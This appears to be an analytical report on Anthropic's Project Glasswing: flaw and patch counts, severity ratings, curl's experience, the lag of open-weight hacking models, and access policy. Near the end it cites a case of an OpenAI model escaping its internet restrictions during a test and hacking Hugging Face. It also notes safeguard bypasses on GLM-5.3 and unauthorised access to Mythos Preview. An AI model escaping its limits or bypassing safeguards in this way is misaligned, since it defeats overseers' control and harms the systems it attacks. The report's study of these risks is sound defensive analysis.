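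The difference between the two counts matters most for the trend. By Garrity's count, maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and November, while Anthropic's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Entries usually appear at about the same time as a patch, so his count of 217 fixes is probably too low.

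Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Garrity's count of fixes is 4% of the 5,087 reported flaws, and Anthropic's is 12%. Both shares are low, though about half of the reports were recent.

A duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and Garrity blamed Anthropic's delays, which give other people time to find and fix the same flaws. But Anthropic had discovered many of the duplicates among flaws it had already reported, and removed them from its totals. Some maintainers had therefore received the same flaw twice, which wasted their time but does not show that outsiders were finding it.

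Garrity's worry still has some support. In September Garrity found that 18 of the flaws Anthropic had made public had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest and that its post ends with an advertisement, but adds that this does not make the numbers wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells the model.

### Why owners patched faster than volunteers

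The partners found far more flaws in their own software than Anthropic found in open-source projects. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries traffic for other companies' websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. In a survey, some partners together reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, but that is a guess, because the partners who answered may be the ones who used the model most.

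A "verified" finding may also still be unpatched. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix what they find in their own products.

Firefox is the best public example. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. That release alone contained 43% as many fixes as Anthropic had counted by November across all the open-source projects it had reported flaws to.

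Firefox is open source too, so access to the code does not explain the difference. Mozilla pays engineers to maintain Firefox, and they could run the model, decide which findings were real, write the patches and ship them in the next release without waiting for an outsider's report. Firefox also updates itself by default, so most users got the fixes without doing anything.

A volunteer who maintains a small library has none of these advantages. When an unfamiliar company sends a long report, the volunteer has to understand it, reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters and write a patch that does not break anything, usually after work. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

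The patch then has to reach the products that contain the library. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The wolfSSL developers have fixed it, but a router or camera that contains wolfSSL is still exposed until its manufacturer adds the new version and the device installs it. Anthropic's count of patches does not include this step.

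In May, Anthropic gave the same explanation for the success of Claude Security, a product that businesses use to scan their own code. Customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a model that anyone could buy. Since these owners fixed flaws quickly without the restricted model, the partners' speed is weak evidence that Mythos Preview itself was the cause.

### Were the flaws as serious as Claude thought?

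Claude rates the severity of each flaw when it first analyses it. In September Garrity looked at the flaws in the ledger that maintainers had also rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe.

Some of this gap could arise even if Claude had no tendency to exaggerate, because less serious flaws may greatly outnumber serious ones. If 20 of every 100 flaws are serious and Claude rates 80% of each kind correctly (both numbers are invented), it would rate 16 serious flaws and 16 others as serious, so half of its "serious" list would be wrong. Anthropic reports the apparently serious flaws first, so maintainers mostly see this list, and Claude's ratings would look badly inflated to them.

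The headline numbers are inflated. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as serious. The security firms confirmed that rating for only 62.4% of those they checked, so Anthropic lowered its estimate of serious flaws to nearly 3,900. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers find Claude's ratings too high.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented complaints come from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl's lead developer signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but was never given it. Someone else eventually used the model to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours, curl's security team concluded that one was a minor flaw, one was an ordinary bug and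 three were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg thought Mythos might be slightly better than those tools. He also stressed that AI is much better than older methods at finding flaws, and warned that projects that do not use it give attackers time to find flaws first.

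Curl is an unusually hard test because it is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, and earlier AI tools had already found the easier flaws. Claude would probably find more flaws in a project that nobody had scanned. The result is a good reason for caution when Claude calls a flaw "confirmed", but it is weak evidence of how many flaws the model finds elsewhere.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers ask for a scan and then judge the findings themselves. Curl joined, and on 5 November received a single email that listed 45 security flaws. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the initial verdicts:

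| Verdict by curl's developers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last of these would have created the very flaw that it warned about.

Claude found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%, but only 11% were security flaws. Anthropic's often-quoted 94.2% is the share of checked flaws that the security firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Curl's developers apply a stricter test, which they had recently tightened. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so overstated severity was not the problem this time. Users had never run into most of the bugs.

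Garrity's main objection to the scanner is that it gives maintainers the work that Anthropic could not keep up with. In its favour, maintainers choose to join, and the reports come with code that reproduces the problem and often a suggested patch. Stenberg found a few of these patches almost right, but most fixes took human effort. At the time of writing, 11 of the problems were unresolved, and Stenberg was thinking about leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

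Since 26 October, curl has also required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported in public. The project made this change in response to the flood of reports from all sources, partly so that more people can help. Its developers evidently think hiding minor flaws is no longer worth the trouble.

Careful checking before reporting can produce much better results on a small scale. Cornelißen used AI to help find 120 flaws in 15 projects, checked and reported them all, and says 80% were fixed. Cornelißen has an interest in presenting this approach as successful, and checking 38,000 candidates as thoroughly would take many more people.

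### What outsiders can check

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but that is hard to establish without those details.

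Anthropic argues that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Its ledger partly addresses the problem. For each finding, the company publishes a hash of the written details, which nobody can use to work out the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the company has changed them. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

The hashes stop Anthropic from rewriting a finding later, but readers can't tell whether a finding is critical or worthless until the details are published. The partners' findings are even less visible, although Techzine reports that Anthropic later let partners share them more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers.

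### Two attacks on 442 flaws

The only public figure on outcomes is Garrity's. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic (0.45%), one in the publishing system Ghost and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. In late September, when Garrity had counted 300 flaws, attackers were also known to have used two.

Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous, which may be right. Both exploited flaws are in software that people expose to the internet. Many of the others are in programs such as LibreOffice, where an attacker would usually have to persuade somebody to open a malicious file.

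But the figure would also be low if Glasswing had worked perfectly. If a flaw's owner patches it before attackers learn of it, no attacks follow, however dangerous the flaw was. Attackers also ignore most flaws. SecurityWeek points out that there are no public reports of anyone exploiting any of curl's 188 catalogued flaws, which people found over many years without Glasswing.

The count also leaves out most of the 4,500 reported flaws that have no patch, and any that partners fixed without a catalogue entry. It may miss attacks that nobody detects. A better test would compare attacks on these flaws with attacks on similar flaws, in similar software, that defenders did not find early.

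### Reported unauthorised access

Restricting a model helps only if outsiders cannot get in. In April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat had been using Mythos Preview continuously since the day Anthropic announced it, though not for attacks. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices.

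Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

If the report is correct, the leak came from Anthropic's own supplier, so more organisations than the partners could let somebody in. The formula for Microsoft's partners gives a rough estimate of the risk. Their leak rate, including suspected leaks, was 0.2% per organisation per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 10% for 50 organisations and 33% for 200. Anthropic can cut off access to a model on its servers as soon as it notices an intruder, which isn't possible with a leaked description of a flaw. Until then, the intruder can look for as many flaws as they like.

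### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Firefox, its users | By April 2026 | 271 fixes in version 150, installed automatically | No public figure | Fielded early; benefit unmeasured |
| Flaws in other partners' products | From about April 2026 | Patches, total unpublished | No public figure | Unknown |
| Reported open-source flaws, users of 680 projects | Maintainers, when Anthropic told them | Patches for 629 of 5,087 by 2 November | Two credited flaws known | No patch yet for most; little known harm |
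| Confirmed but unreported open-source flaws | Anthropic and its reviewers | None from the programme | None known | No working countermeasure yet |

A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, which fits easily within a head start of nine or 34 weeks, but the backlog is too large to clear in that time at the current pace. Maintainers fixed 208 reported flaws in the eight weeks to 2 November, about 26 a week. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years. To finish by June 2027, the later end of Anthropic's forecast for rival models, maintainers would have to work nearly six times as fast. If half of the reports were too trivial to fix, they would still have to work nearly three times as fast. Even then, Anthropic would have to stop sending new reports.

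## How long a head start lasts for AI, and proposals for using it

At their autumn 2026 pace, open-source maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported to them. That delay matters more the sooner attackers get a model like Mythos Preview that they can run without safeguards. Anthropic had expected this no earlier than December 2026, but by late September its researchers wrote that the first such model had arrived.

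### How far attackers' models trail

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

The jump was in writing exploits for known flaws. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations had 3.6 times as many serious flaws in the public catalogue as in an average period of 2025. But Glasswing's partners had received up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain was mainly that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

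A model seven months ahead of the trend does not necessarily give defenders a seven-month lead over attackers. The easiest way for an attacker to get a model without safeguards is to download an open-weight one, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

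Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag in general ability as three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

Adding the two figures gives a simple forecast that, if the trend had held, closed models in general would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, and open-weight models four to seven months later, between March and June 2027.

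An open-weight model came close much sooner. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and had published its weights by early September, five months after Glasswing began. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

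Anthropic has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous because it sells closed ones, and GLM-5.3 is further behind on other tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives it 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

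The next open-weight model narrowed the gap again. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot's new model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material on cyberattacks from its training, so the removal cut the gain by about a sixth. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls such a frank account unusual for a model launch. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, after which anyone could download them and try to train the missing skills back in.

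In July, a joint British and American test gave Kimi K3 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot's own score for K3 is so close to this that the company probably used a similar test. If so, an open-weight model took about three months to pass the level of July's best American models.

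A lag of a given length is worth more when models improve faster. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of how long AI hacking ability takes to double fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. With a doubling time of *t* months, a lead of *m* months makes the defenders' model

2^(m/t)

times as capable as the attackers'. Six months gives a factor of 1.7 at the old rate and 2.4 at the new one. But the people who install patches don't work any faster because the model is better.

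Prices have also fallen. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 at list prices and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. An attacker with the same budget could make about 45 times as many attempts. The saving was smaller for the more capable GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

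### From a published fix to an attack

Open-weight models could also shorten the time defenders have to deliver a fix after writing it. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so outsiders can read a security fix before the next version delivers it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this public information and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

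The published fixes alone were not enough for the model to attack the latest versions. It also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Building and testing the whole setup cost more than $100,000, and spending about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

Closed source code gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

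The organisations Verizon studied took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw completely, about twenty times the time available to GLM-5.3 for attacking one. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This works for a browser that updates itself, but it helps much less with an open-source library that other companies build into their products.

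Records of real attacks do not show this speed yet. In a review covering 2026, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. But that is a short period, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

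Attackers may also lack the skill to use these models well. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still needed skilled people to direct the models and check the results. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects this obstacle to shrink. Criminals already sell each other malware and stolen passwords, and Saxe thinks they will also sell access to open-weight models and the software for directing them.

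### Adaptation buffers and differential access

Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer assumes that a dangerous ability will spread whatever its first developer does. In a 2025 essay, Toner therefore opposes trying to keep AI abilities out of the wrong hands and recommends using the time before they spread to prepare. This gives defenders a deadline, but somebody still has to decide who should prepare and how.

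In a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organisations whose software others depend on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all became Glasswing partners.

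A year later, Ee and Kraprayoon thought the developers had carried out only half of the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI controlled who could use their models, but neither had a concrete plan for the organisations that needed help most. A water company with a login and free credits still needs staff who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and repair it without shutting off the water. Ee and Kraprayoon compare what is missing to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines and their distribution, and they want the government to organise three steps:

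1. Decide whom to help first: suppliers of energy, water, transport and communications, and makers of widely shared software and network equipment.
2. Turn models into tools that these organisations can use, and test the tools on simulated copies of their control systems.
3. Send engineers to install the tools, because the smallest organisations cannot hire them.

ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is funding a small version of the second step, with more than $40 million for tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment.

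Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that training enough skilled people could take years, while open-weight models trail frontier models by months. A programme started in 2026 would therefore do little about Mythos Preview's abilities and more about those of later models. They also note that the buffer itself delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

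### Vetted access or general release

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admits more organisations than Glasswing. Defenders who qualify get a version of the model made for security work, with fewer restrictions for those in higher tiers. OpenAI calls this "controlled acceleration" and proposes extending it to allied democracies. The first such model was GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was about as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, according to outside tests cited by Axios.

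The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to both programmes. It says they favour large, well-known companies, and that many of OpenAI's first vetted defenders were already Glasswing partners. Smaller banks and hospitals have to wait while attackers use whatever tools they can get. R Street thinks broad access favours defenders, because a bank can scan its own source code and remove a flaw permanently, whereas an attacker can only exploit it. It also doubts that restricting access achieves much. The security company Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the relevant code for one of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries, and all eight found the flaw.

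These two objections weaken each other. If cheap models can find the same flaws, the bank that Anthropic left out can use them and loses little by waiting for access. But Aisle chose the code that the models examined, and that choice is a large part of the work. The excluded bank probably loses most when checking reported flaws, because Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than cheap models and a small security team has little time for them.

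The complaint that private companies decide who gets protection is harder to answer. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself. But a government can also choose badly, as when the export order of 12 June left defenders without Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ee and Kraprayoon think society should decide collectively which abilities justify restriction, though they do not say through which institution.

A third option is to release the model to everyone with safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI urged Anthropic to do this with Mythos, even if the public version refused too many hacking requests at first. He argued that a developer learns much more about a model once the public uses it. Anthropic took this approach when it released Fable 5 in June.

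Safeguards also block defenders, because the first steps of attacking and defending a network look the same. Brian Williamson, writing for CEPA, describes a security test in which an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face asked commercial models for help with its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which worked. Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, but it only helps organisations that register before they need it.

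Williamson concludes that governments should welcome open models and avoid rules that delay defenders. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face could run a large model itself and had the staff to investigate, so its experience is a poor guide to how a small hospital would have managed.

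All these programmes depend on what companies outside them do. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is already too late to limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gave vetted security companies a two-week head start to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. Two weeks could not replace the months that Glasswing's partners had expected. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly do not cover open-source ones.

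### Where disclosure helps defenders most

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to predict which kinds of knowledge help defenders when published. It followed the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software industry's term for telling a maker about a flaw before making it public. Its critics replied with another idea from the field, that secrecy never protects anyone for long.

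Publication helps attackers only if they would not have learned the same thing anyway and are able to use it. It helps defenders if they did not already know, if publication leads more people to work on a fix, if a fix is possible and if the fix can spread cheaply. The last two conditions explain most of the differences between fields:

| Field | Can defenders make a fix? | Can it spread quickly? |
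|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Usually, within weeks | Often, by automatic update |
| Locks that share a master key | Only by giving up the master key | No, somebody has to change every lock |
| New viruses | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine | Only person by person |
| Impersonation and persuasion by AI | Detectors help somewhat | No, people have to change whom they trust |

Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the last row with criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. A detector would have to listen to ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people, and attackers could train their AI to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse will often do more harm than good, and that this will happen more often than with publishing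 software flaws.

For software, then, the framework favours wide access, as OpenAI and R Street do. That assumes fixes spread quickly. They do for a browser or a cloud service, but much less so for a hospital scanner or a software library maintained by a volunteer. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for this difference by asking whether one party can impose a fix centrally or many people have to act. By that test, software belongs in at least two rows of the table.

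In biology and persuasion the framework favours restriction, but a head start of four to seven months is less useful there. The first Western Covid-19 vaccines took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and many people waited months longer for a dose. Defenders could not finish preparing during the head start, so restricting a model that could help somebody make a virus would protect people mostly by delaying the attacker. Ee and Kraprayoon expect adaptation buffers to matter in biology too, but they wrote their plan for software.

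In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon release the same thing, and to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is reasonable advice if others might follow, but it is much less useful to Anthropic if Z.ai publishes a similar model's weights anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on examples and doesn't measure harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. For persuasion, the main test of staged release is GPT-2, which others copied within months and which did little visible harm.

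Glasswing could provide a better test for software. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access eight weeks after the first partners, so researchers could compare how often attackers broke into organisations in each group. They would need the names, which Anthropic has not published. The groups also differ in more than timing, because Anthropic chose the second one largely from power, water and healthcare.
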